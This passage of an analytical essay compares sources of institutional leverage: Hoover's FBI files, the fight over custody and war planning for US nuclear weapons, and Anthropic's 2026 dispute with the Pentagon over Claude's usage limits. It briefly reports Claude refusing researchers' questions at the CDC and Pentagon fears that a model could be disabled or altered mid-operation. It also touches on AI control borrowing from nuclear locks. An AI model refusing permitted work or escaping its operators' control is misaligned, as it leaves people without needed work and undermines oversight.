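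The two explanations overlap, because a president who asked the FBI for favours against his opponents gave its director evidence that he had done so. In 1967 a White House aide asked for information on several officials, including any connections they had to Robert Kennedy, and told the FBI that Johnson wanted no record of the request. The aide also asked the FBI to send its replies to a more junior colleague, so that nobody who saw them would suspect that the president had asked. Cartha DeLoach, the FBI's contact with the White House, made a record anyway, and later testified that he thought any instruction from the White House should be documented.

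Richard Nixon had this problem in 1971. William Sullivan, a senior FBI official who had fallen out with Hoover, gave the records of the administration's wiretaps to Robert Mardian at the Justice Department. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman testified that Mardian feared Hoover's agents would break in and take them back, as TIME reported. On Nixon's instructions, Ehrlichman moved the records to a White House safe. That autumn Nixon met Hoover, hoping to persuade him to retire, but did not get his resignation. In a conversation taped at the White House in October, Nixon worried that Hoover might bring the administration down with him. Nixon also faced an election the next year, and conservatives still admired Hoover.

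The best evidence about threats may no longer exist. TIME's *FBI* reports that Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, told a House subcommittee that she had gone through the papers at his home after his death and had them all burned or shredded. She said they contained no official business. FBI sources were certain that he had kept sensitive files on journalists, former White House aides and possibly Nixon. Other papers survived, including a set that the historian Athan Theoharis edited for microfilm (Theoharis and Schipper, *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File*). Because so much is missing, the lack of a written threat is weak evidence that Hoover never made one.

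Hoover may not have needed to make any threats. A senator who believed that Hoover had a damaging file on him would be careful whether or not the file existed. Hoover's leverage rested on real files, but it also depended partly on what people believed he had.

Popularity and usefulness probably explain most of Hoover's career. Fear mattered more at the end, when Nixon wanted him gone but still hesitated. The share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the FBI did not collapse until after Hoover's death, falling to 52% in 1973 and 37% in 1975, so nobody can know whether his files alone would have kept him in office. Moses, by contrast, lost his reputation while he still had his toll revenue.

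Hoover's independence is also easy to exaggerate. In 1968 Johnson wanted telephone records from the campaign of Spiro Agnew, the Republican candidate for vice president. Hoover told DeLoach not to give in, then ordered the check the next day. He defied a president most clearly in 1970, when he objected to a plan Nixon had approved for burglaries and wider surveillance of domestic radicals. Nixon withdrew the plan within days. But mostly Hoover gave presidents what they asked for, which kept him in his job and left him free to run the FBI as he liked.

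### Limits on later directors

In 1968, while Hoover was still director, Congress required the Senate to confirm future directors, and in 1976 it limited each of them to a single ten-year term. The limit lets a later president replace a powerful director without a confrontation by waiting for the term to end. Congress can waive the limit, as it did in 2011 when it gave Robert Mueller two extra years.

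The ten-year term does not protect a director from dismissal. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 and Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, both well before the directors' terms ended.

Other changes affected how the FBI gathers information. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines on when it could investigate domestic groups. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee that year, and the House followed in 1977. Since 1978 the government has needed a court order for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The FBI still holds a great deal of information that could damage politicians, but its directors have less time to use it, and judges and members of Congress are more likely to find out if they do.

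## American nuclear weapons after 1945: who controls a decisive weapon

Neither Moses's toll money nor Hoover's files could have defeated an army. From 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No government had ever come closer to a decisive capability, although at first the United States had very few bombs and would have needed weeks to launch an attack.

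American officials argued for 21 years over which public body should hold nuclear weapons. The military eventually got all of them, and its commanders planned nuclear war with little interference from civilians. But no general used the weapons to take over the government, or even to keep his job.

### Civilian custody

The Army ran the wartime project that built the bomb, and in 1946 Congress had to decide who should keep the weapons in peacetime. General Leslie Groves, who had led the project, objected to civilian custody, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed that August, created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilians, and made it responsible for developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. The president could order the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces when he thought national defence required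 it.

Custody means physical possession of a weapon, which is different from authority to order its use. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, describes how Truman reserved that decision for himself after the attacks on Japan. But nobody had set out a formal policy. CrimeReads reports that Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could authorize an atomic attack. Civilian custody made the question less urgent because the military did not possess the bombs.

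In April 1947 the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. According to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the written report left the number blank and Truman was shocked when he heard the number.

The military repeatedly asked for custody of the bombs. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the bombs in the United States. On July 21, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. According to a National Security Archive record of their meeting, the reasons for the request were that the people who would drop the bomb should be familiar with it and that a single command should control everything needed for an attack. In another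 account of the meeting, also from the Archive, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall said that 98% of the money for atomic energy had gone to weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

The AEC answered that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain and that scientists needed access to them to improve the designs. Truman refused the request. In a statement on July 24, he called custody of the weapons a "proper function of the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948).

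The military accepted President Truman's refusal to give it custody of the bombs, but it also trained people to take over if he changed his mind. By 1950, one storage site, Baker, had 11 employees of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and repaired the bombs. The AEC could not have run the site without them. If they had decided to take the bombs, the 11 civilians could hardly have stopped them, so civilian custody already depended on the military's willingness to respect it.

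### How the military got the weapons

The early bombs came in two parts. A nuclear capsule held the material that made the atomic explosion possible, and the rest was the casing, conventional explosives and electronics. The AEC could therefore hand over the larger part and keep the capsule.

In June 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bombs without capsules for training. Soon afterwards he let it store others in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. On April 6, 1951, he approved the transfer of a small number of capsules. Gordon Dean, who now chaired the AEC, found out about the request indirectly and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided.

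Eisenhower went much further. In June 1953 he let the military have capsules to match the bombs it already kept on ships and at overseas sites where no other government's consent was needed. In 1955 he reserved for the AEC only dispersed weapons above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The next year the AEC agreed that military officers could act as its custodians, so they could take charge of these weapons while the AEC still officially held them. In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military formal custody of every weapon outside a central reserve.

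| Date | Weapons | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1947 | 13 | The AEC held all of them. |
| Mid-1951 | 438 | The AEC held nearly all. The Air Force had a few complete bombs on Guam. |
| Early 1953 | About 1,000 | The AEC held all but a few dozen. |
| Mid-1959 | 12,305 | The military held all dispersed weapons, and the AEC held the central reserve. |
| January 1961 | About 18,000 | The military held about 90%. |
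| 1967 | 31,255 | From March, the military held every finished weapon. |

The totals for 1947, 1951 and 1959 come from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The figures for 1953 and 1961 come from Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012). The 1967 total, the highest ever, comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

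The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) control over its remaining weapons also weakened. From 1956 it had to hand them all over automatically if any of several commanders declared a defence emergency. Its agreement with the Department of Defense named the head of Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range bombers, as one of them. Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, at first to defend the United States against air attack. In 1960 he took back part of the commanders' power by requiring an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority before the AEC released its reserve.

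*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* forwarded an AEC paper on custody to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961. According to the paper, the AEC's serious resistance ended in the spring of 1956.

Wellerstein points out that no single decision ended civilian custody. The Soviet bomb test in 1949 made presidents worry more about having to respond quickly, and later commissioners were less determined than Lilienthal to keep the weapons. Newer bombs also had their nuclear material sealed inside, so the AEC could no longer hold it in a separate capsule. But Wellerstein doubts that technology forced the change, since designers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

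The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the guardians*, treats the dispute as a choice between two kinds of control. Under assertive control, civilians keep a close hold on the weapons and on how the military handles them. Under delegative control, they set general policy and leave the rest to officers. Both carry risks, because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise, but a precaution against unauthorized use may delay an authorized attack. During the 1950s presidents worried more about delay and moved towards delegation.

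### The Joint Committee and the locks

Congress had its own means of watching the weapons, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could also send bills to both chambers. It had its own technical staff. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and after 1954 so did the Defense Department. From 1958 a nuclear agreement with an ally had to wait 60 days while the committee examined it, and the two chambers could block it without the president's signature. (In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in this way.)

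The committee used these powers most effectively over weapons in Europe. The United States had begun storing warheads there for its NATO allies to fire if war broke out, but the law barred it from giving up possession before then. An American custodian usually withheld an essential part, such as the plug that armed the warhead. Supplying that part took too long for aircraft that had to be ready within 15 minutes, so in 1960 NATO's commander let allied aircraft stand on alert with complete American bombs attached. The Defense Department did not promptly tell the committee.

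Members disagreed about what the law required. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States was already sharing possession when it attached a bomb to an ally's plane. Representative Chet Holifield thought the country lost possession once the plane took off. The State and Defense departments said the arrangement was legal. State Department officials had little direct knowledge of how the arrangement worked, and according to OpEdNews, they assured NATO's commander that security was a matter for officers in the field.

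Holifield led a subcommittee on an inspection trip to Europe in late 1960. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with it, later recalled a lone American soldier with a rifle guarding allied planes loaded with American bombs. The subcommittee reported that both departments had failed to comply with the intent of the law and recommended a lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

In April 1962 Kennedy ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code, as quickly as possible. The people guarding the weapon receive the code only with an order to use the weapon. A president can therefore let an ally or a distant commander hold a weapon without giving them the ability to fire it. Some plans for controlling advanced AI borrow this idea.

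A lock helps against a thief or a disobedient pilot, but much less against the commanders who set and distribute the codes. A dispute over the Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos in the United States and whose launch system needed its own code, shows how much this could matter. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command had set this code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977. He said the crews' checklist included confirming that the dials showed only zeros. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

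Blair had served on launch crews in the early 1970s, so he was in a position to know. But the Air Force had its own records, and no public document settles the matter. If Blair was right, the command installed the lock that civilians wanted and then made it useless, probably because it feared that the code would not arrive during a war. Even then, one officer could not have launched a missile alone, because two had to turn their keys together and a second crew elsewhere normally had to do the same.

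Critics accused the Joint Committee of promoting the nuclear programme it was meant to supervise. Senator Brien McMahon, its chairman from 1949 to 1952, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb and to make many more atomic bombs. The committee also pushed for nuclear submarines and power stations. It fits Niskanen's expectation that the legislators who most want a service will run the committee that oversees it. Secrecy made it hard for the rest of Congress to question the committee's advice.

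The charge is fair about the number of weapons but less convincing about custody. The committee found a custody practice that the executive had not properly disclosed, and helped to change it. Legislators who wanted more weapons could still care a great deal about who held them. In 1974 Congress broke up the AEC, which had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee.

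### Strategic Air Command and the 1960 war plan

The military gained the most independence in deciding how to fight a nuclear war. Strategic Air Command (SAC), under General Curtis LeMay from 1948 to 1957, chose most of the targets and planned the attacks on them. Because of secrecy, very few people could question its choices. In 1951 LeMay stopped sending his yearly war plans to the Joint Chiefs for the required review.

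Technical complexity also protected the plans. In April 1949, after an Air Force briefing, Truman asked the Joint Chiefs how likely the bombers were to reach their targets and what the bombing would achieve. The chiefs ordered a thorough study, which appeared ten months later. On their instructions, it left out the bombing's effect on Soviet military strength and will to fight, though another military committee had examined that question.

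SAC also had operational control of the bombers. It worked out the routes, refuelling and timing, so changing one target could mean rearranging many flights, which few people outside the command could do. According to the National Security Archive, by the mid-1950s SAC's commanders assumed that they would have to strike first if warned of a Soviet attack. Robert Sprague, who reviewed the country's defences for Eisenhower in 1957, recalled LeMay telling him that this was LeMay's own policy, not national policy. Only the president could lawfully order such an attack, except where he had given permission in advance. But SAC had prepared the plan he would have to use, and in a crisis he would not have had time to ask for another. His position resembled that of an Oregon voter who had to accept the school board's budget or close the schools.

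In 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates ordered a single nuclear war plan for all the services, partly because the Air Force and the Navy were aiming at many of the same targets. He put Thomas Power, the commander of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), in charge of writing it. The Navy objected that this would let SAC dominate the plan, and in November Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to examine it.

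Kistiakowsky found that the planners were using far more weapons than they needed. Under the plan, a full American first strike would send more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Planners calculated blast damage but largely ignored fire and fallout, so they underestimated what each bomb would do. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes how one of Kistiakowsky's colleagues looked up a Soviet city similar in size to Hiroshima. The plan assigned it four bombs with a combined power more than 500 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

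The plan also gave the president almost no choice about whom to attack. The United States would strike China even if China had taken no part in the war, and David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected to this. Eisenhower told an aide that Kistiakowsky's findings frightened him, but he approved the plan in December.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, heard a briefing on the nuclear war plan in February 1961 and ordered a revision. The new version, finished in 1962, let a president spare China, eastern Europe or Soviet cities. The Strategic Air Command's independence had limits, because a defence secretary who understood the plan could have it changed. But even the smaller attack options were enormous, and civilian officials who reviewed the target lists again around 1990 still found much duplication.

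### Why the weapons did not bring political power

The military probably obeyed mostly because the president controlled military careers and civilians controlled the money. Another reason is that a nuclear weapon is nearly useless in a domestic dispute. Three other common explanations are less convincing on their own.

Around 1950, a bomb assembly team had 77 trained men and took a day or more to prepare one bomb, which made it hard for a small group to seize a usable weapon. By 1960, some aircraft stood on alert with complete bombs attached, and far fewer people could have carried out an attack. Yet there is little sign that officers became bolder towards politicians during the 1950s, which suggests that the number of people needed had not been the main safeguard.

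Rivalry between the services helped civilians find out what the military was doing. Navy officers criticized the Strategic Air Command's (SAC) war plan because they had their own missiles and budget to defend, so Eisenhower heard objections that SAC would not have raised. Rivalry did much less to restrain the services' demands. General James Gavin estimated that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. The services also mostly agreed that the military should have custody of the weapons, though some pressed harder for it than others.

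Officers' professional norms are harder to test, because a commander who believes in civilian authority behaves much like one who expects to be dismissed for defying it. Norms probably explain why the military spent two decades seeking custody through letters and committees and never took the bombs. They did not stop LeMay from withholding his war plans or treating a first strike as his own policy. Feaver focuses on such operational decisions, including where to keep weapons and how ready they should be. An officer could take over many of these decisions and still think of himself as loyal to the president.

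The bomb itself was a poor tool for bargaining with American politicians. A general who threatened to destroy an American city unless Congress raised his budget would have been threatening his own country, and few of his subordinates would have helped him. The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister, and they had Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. The coup still collapsed within three days, because crowds protested and many soldiers would not attack them.

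A threat to stop work would have been more believable. Politicians needed bombers and missiles ready to deter the Soviet Union, so commanders who refused to keep them ready would have had material leverage. But a president could have replaced those commanders with other officers who knew how to do the job. Politicians therefore had a fairly good fallback, as long as enough of the military stayed loyal.

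Presidents removed commanders or declined to reappoint them, and the commanders left. Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur from command in the Korean War on April 11, 1951, five days after approving the first transfer of complete bombs, which he had entrusted to the Air Force chief of staff rather than to MacArthur. In 1963 Kennedy declined to reappoint Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, who had clashed with McNamara during the Cuban missile crisis. Although the Navy had submarines armed with nuclear missiles by then, Anderson left to become ambassador to Portugal.

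Civilians also decided how many weapons to buy and where to put them. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs recommended a stockpile of 51,000 to 73,000 warheads by 1968, but the stockpile never went much above 31,000. It still grew enormously, so civilians did not resist the military's requests very firmly. They were stricter about where the weapons went. In December 1962 Kennedy rejected the military's plan to disperse more weapons. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the Joint Chiefs asked in 1966 for more warheads in NATO Europe than the president's ceiling allowed, and called the ceiling arbitrary and illogical. The Defense Department told them the ceiling would stay, and the Joint Chiefs rewrote their plan to fit it.

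## Anthropic and the US government in 2026: AI capability as bargaining power

In 2026 Donald Trump faced a refusal from the head of Anthropic, a private company whose AI the military was already using. Trump could not dismiss him, whereas a president could replace any general who refused to cooperate over nuclear weapons.

Anthropic is a private company, so Congress doesn't choose its leaders or approve its budget. But its dispute with the government is good evidence of how much bargaining power comes from holding advanced AI that a government wants. Officials stated their demands openly, used several of the government's powers against the company, and then had to defend their actions in two courts.

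### The demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that writes text and computer code and can carry out tasks with little supervision. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

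Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. For example, officials could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks. But the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed draft contracts back and forth for three months.

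Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon and its partners from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

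These threats are hard to reconcile, since officials would exclude a supplier because it is dangerous but compel it to cooperate because it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The sanctions

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that relied on it, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that period. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

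Agencies obeyed Trump's order within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the next week. The day after the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members once had legal protection from dismissal, turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations of Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic was the first American company publicly designated under a procurement law meant to stop foreign sabotage, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The government took its reasons from a four-page memorandum in which Michael called the company hostile and warned that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract,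 saying "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases, because challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Lin in San Francisco.

Lin (2026) suspended the sanctions at issue in her court on March 26, but added that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully change suppliers. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 act. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the supply of vital AI during a war, according to the reasoning quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

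The final rulings also went different ways:

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Lin struck down the designation on August 27. | The appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. |
| Why the government acted, according to the judges | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
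| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation. | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts. |

Lin relied heavily on how Claude reaches the military. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and after that it can't change the model, shut it off or see what users ask. The government eventually conceded this and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin found no evidence that the company would do that. She also doubted that Michael could have believed his own memorandum, given the email he sent two days after writing it.

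The appeals judges considered only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and gave him the benefit of the doubt because it concerned national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they found that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a military operation would breach its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths, whatever the company's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 act required malicious intent.

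This evidence was weaker than it sounds. The refusals happened at the CDC, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin found that an unnamed executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company had no objection. But the majority had a separate reason for caution, which is that nobody can fully predict what a model like Claude will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. However, the models of Anthropic's rivals are equally unpredictable.

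The courts' accounts of the government's motives conflict less than they seem to, because the judges reviewed different acts. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic and told its contractors to do the same on Pentagon work, but not why Hegseth tried to stop those contractors from buying Claude for unrelated business, an attempt that only Lin reviewed.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep requiring contractors to remove Claude from its projects, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

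### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth argued on democratic grounds that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say in whether Amodei runs Anthropic. Hegseth also accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

The Pentagon also objected on practical grounds that a commander needs to know before a battle whether a tool will be available. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He later pointed out that the Pentagon's suppliers mostly make weapons, so a product they can't use for weapons is of little use to them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that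 a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a company becoming essential to military missions and then keeping control over which lawful missions it will support.

Anthropic agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it defended its two limits on narrower grounds. Its engineers did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and a manufacturer is usually well placed to know what its product can't do. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

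The argument about reliability is the stronger of the two, but it justifies a limit only until the technology improves. The argument about surveillance is a case for new legislation. Congress could write those rules, and many people who share Amodei's worry might still prefer that a company not write them in the meantime. But a company that declines to sell something is not governing anyone as long as the buyer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

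Hegseth's accusation therefore depends on how replaceable Claude was. If he had many other suppliers, as he told Amodei, Anthropic could deny him only its own product. Otherwise, Anthropic would have decided, through its terms of service, what the military could do with the best AI available.

### What changed after Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at finding and repairing weaknesses in software. The company offered the model for defensive computer security work rather than releasing it generally, and briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access.

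Senior White House officials met Amodei on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's products after Trump's order. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared the company a danger to its systems.

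Mythos seems to have affected how officials behaved, though it may be too simple to conclude that the government changed its mind once it saw something it needed. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, citing what it could do. In the August ruling, Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

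But there are two reasons to be careful. Lin's injunction had taken effect a few days before the announcement, so civilian agencies could already use Anthropic's products again. And Michael was trying to reach a deal in early March, before the announcement, so the wish to cooperate did not begin with Mythos.

The new model also did not help Anthropic in the original dispute. The government kept defending the sanctions in both courts. In early June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the designation, and the designation stayed in force. Officials seem to have treated computer security as a separate transaction, in which they could accept Anthropic's help without giving way on weapons or surveillance.

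### How hard Claude was to replace

Trump wrote that "we don't need" Anthropic's technology, but his order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it. The military was relying on Claude at the time. Freedom Bunker, repeating a CNBC report, says the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military had also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

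Other suppliers were ready to take over. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A commercial partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before anyone could use it, because a new version replaces the old one completely. They could presumably test a competitor's model in much the same way.

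Switching still took time and money. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products that had Claude built in, and staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had to work out what depended on it. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until around the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 11 it was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives September 30 as the deadline for ending all activities involving the company.

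The Pentagon therefore needed about seven months to replace a supplier that it was using in a war. By November, according to Michael, it no longer used Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon was willing to switch, which suggests that any loss in quality was tolerable. But that doesn't prove that the new models do the work equally well, and the Pentagon has an obvious interest in saying that it can manage without Anthropic.

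This timetable also helps to explain Hegseth's contradictory threats. On February 27 the military had no other model in place for the same classified work, but by the autumn it had much better alternatives. Anthropic's leverage was strongest at the time of the ultimatum and weakened every month after that.

Officials quickly made an exception for Mythos, which suggests that it may have been harder to replace. But the exception would lose its value to Anthropic once a competitor offered a model that could find software flaws just as well.

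### What the capability bought

Anthropic's technology got the company attention. Hegseth negotiated in person with a supplier he could have dropped, and Michael kept sending drafts after the formal break. The technology also stayed in the Pentagon's systems for months longer than an ordinary supplier's product probably would have. After April, the company had access to senior officials who might otherwise have avoided it.

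Anthropic did not get the contract it wanted. It formally kept its usage limits, but the military took the work elsewhere, so the limits now restrict only what the Pentagon does with Claude, not its use of AI in general.

Anthropic also could not have enforced its limits on the models it had already delivered. The limits existed only in the contract, since the company had no way to see or prevent a forbidden use. It could withhold the next version, which matters in a field where models improve quickly. But that pressure works slowly, and the Pentagon had time to find other suppliers before it felt much effect.

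Anthropic's strongest protection was legal. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had punished the company without giving it a chance to respond. A company with no advanced AI could have won on the same grounds. The medical associations' case over Kennedy's vaccine panel was similar.

Income from private customers also protected Anthropic. The government could stop buying from Anthropic, but it could cut off the company's other income only by frightening those customers away. Hegseth's ban on dealings with defence contractors would have partly done this. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company told the court that the sanctions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. After Lin blocked the ban, this income was largely out of the government's reach, much like Triborough's tolls. On November 19 Anthropic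 sold shares to the public for the first time, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to Adevărul, though it fell back towards the offer price the next morning.

Most of the government's powers survived the dispute:

- **Buying:** Both courts agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers. Under the 2018 act it can also make its contractors remove Claude from their work for it.
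- **Compulsion:** Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on whether it would have worked. It might have freed the existing model from its restrictions, but future models would still have depended on the work of Anthropic's engineers.
- **Legislation:** Congress could still regulate autonomous weapons and surveillance, or change the procurement laws. Hegseth notified the relevant committees of the designation without saying what milder measures he had considered, as the law required, and they did not ask for more information.

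What the government lost, at least for now, was the ability to punish the company outside its own contracts.

### If Anthropic had been a public agency

If Amodei had run a federal agency, Trump could probably have ended the dispute in a day by dismissing him and appointing somebody who would accept the Pentagon's terms. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a law limiting dismissal might not have protected him. Congress could also have cut the agency's funds, and the agency would have had no private customers to make up the difference.

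Its officials would also have had weaker speech rights. Courts apply more lenient rules when the government restrains the speech of its own employees, but Lin refused to apply them to Anthropic because the sanctions went far beyond an ordinary contract decision. Amodei in effect criticized the president in an essay. The head of a public agency who did the same could lose the job and would have little hope of winning it back in court.

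A public body might also be harder to control than Anthropic was. The Pentagon could change suppliers because several companies were selling advanced models. A government that put all development of such models into one public body, or banned others from doing it, would not have that option.

A public body might also run the AI itself and let the armed forces send it requests, whereas Anthropic handed over finished models. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic's leaders might shut off Claude or change how it worked during a military operation. Within a week he had dropped the claim, because the company could do neither. The staff of a body that kept the model weights on its own computers could do either, and a new director appointed by the president would need their help to keep the system running.

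## Proposed government bodies to run advanced AI

No government body appears to build or run AI as advanced as the leading companies' models, although one could be doing so in secret. Several writers have proposed how such a body should make decisions. Some of them worry that nobody could control the body once its AI was good enough.

### What the US government has set up

The Super Intelligence Force is a committee that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other named leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Readers can infer little about the committee's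 work from its name because, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, an order of September 29 had directed federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

The Force coordinates other agencies and reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and suggest how agencies could respond better using their existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the Force will not be a research laboratory. It therefore has no AI to withhold from anyone. Trump can also dismiss all four of its named leaders.

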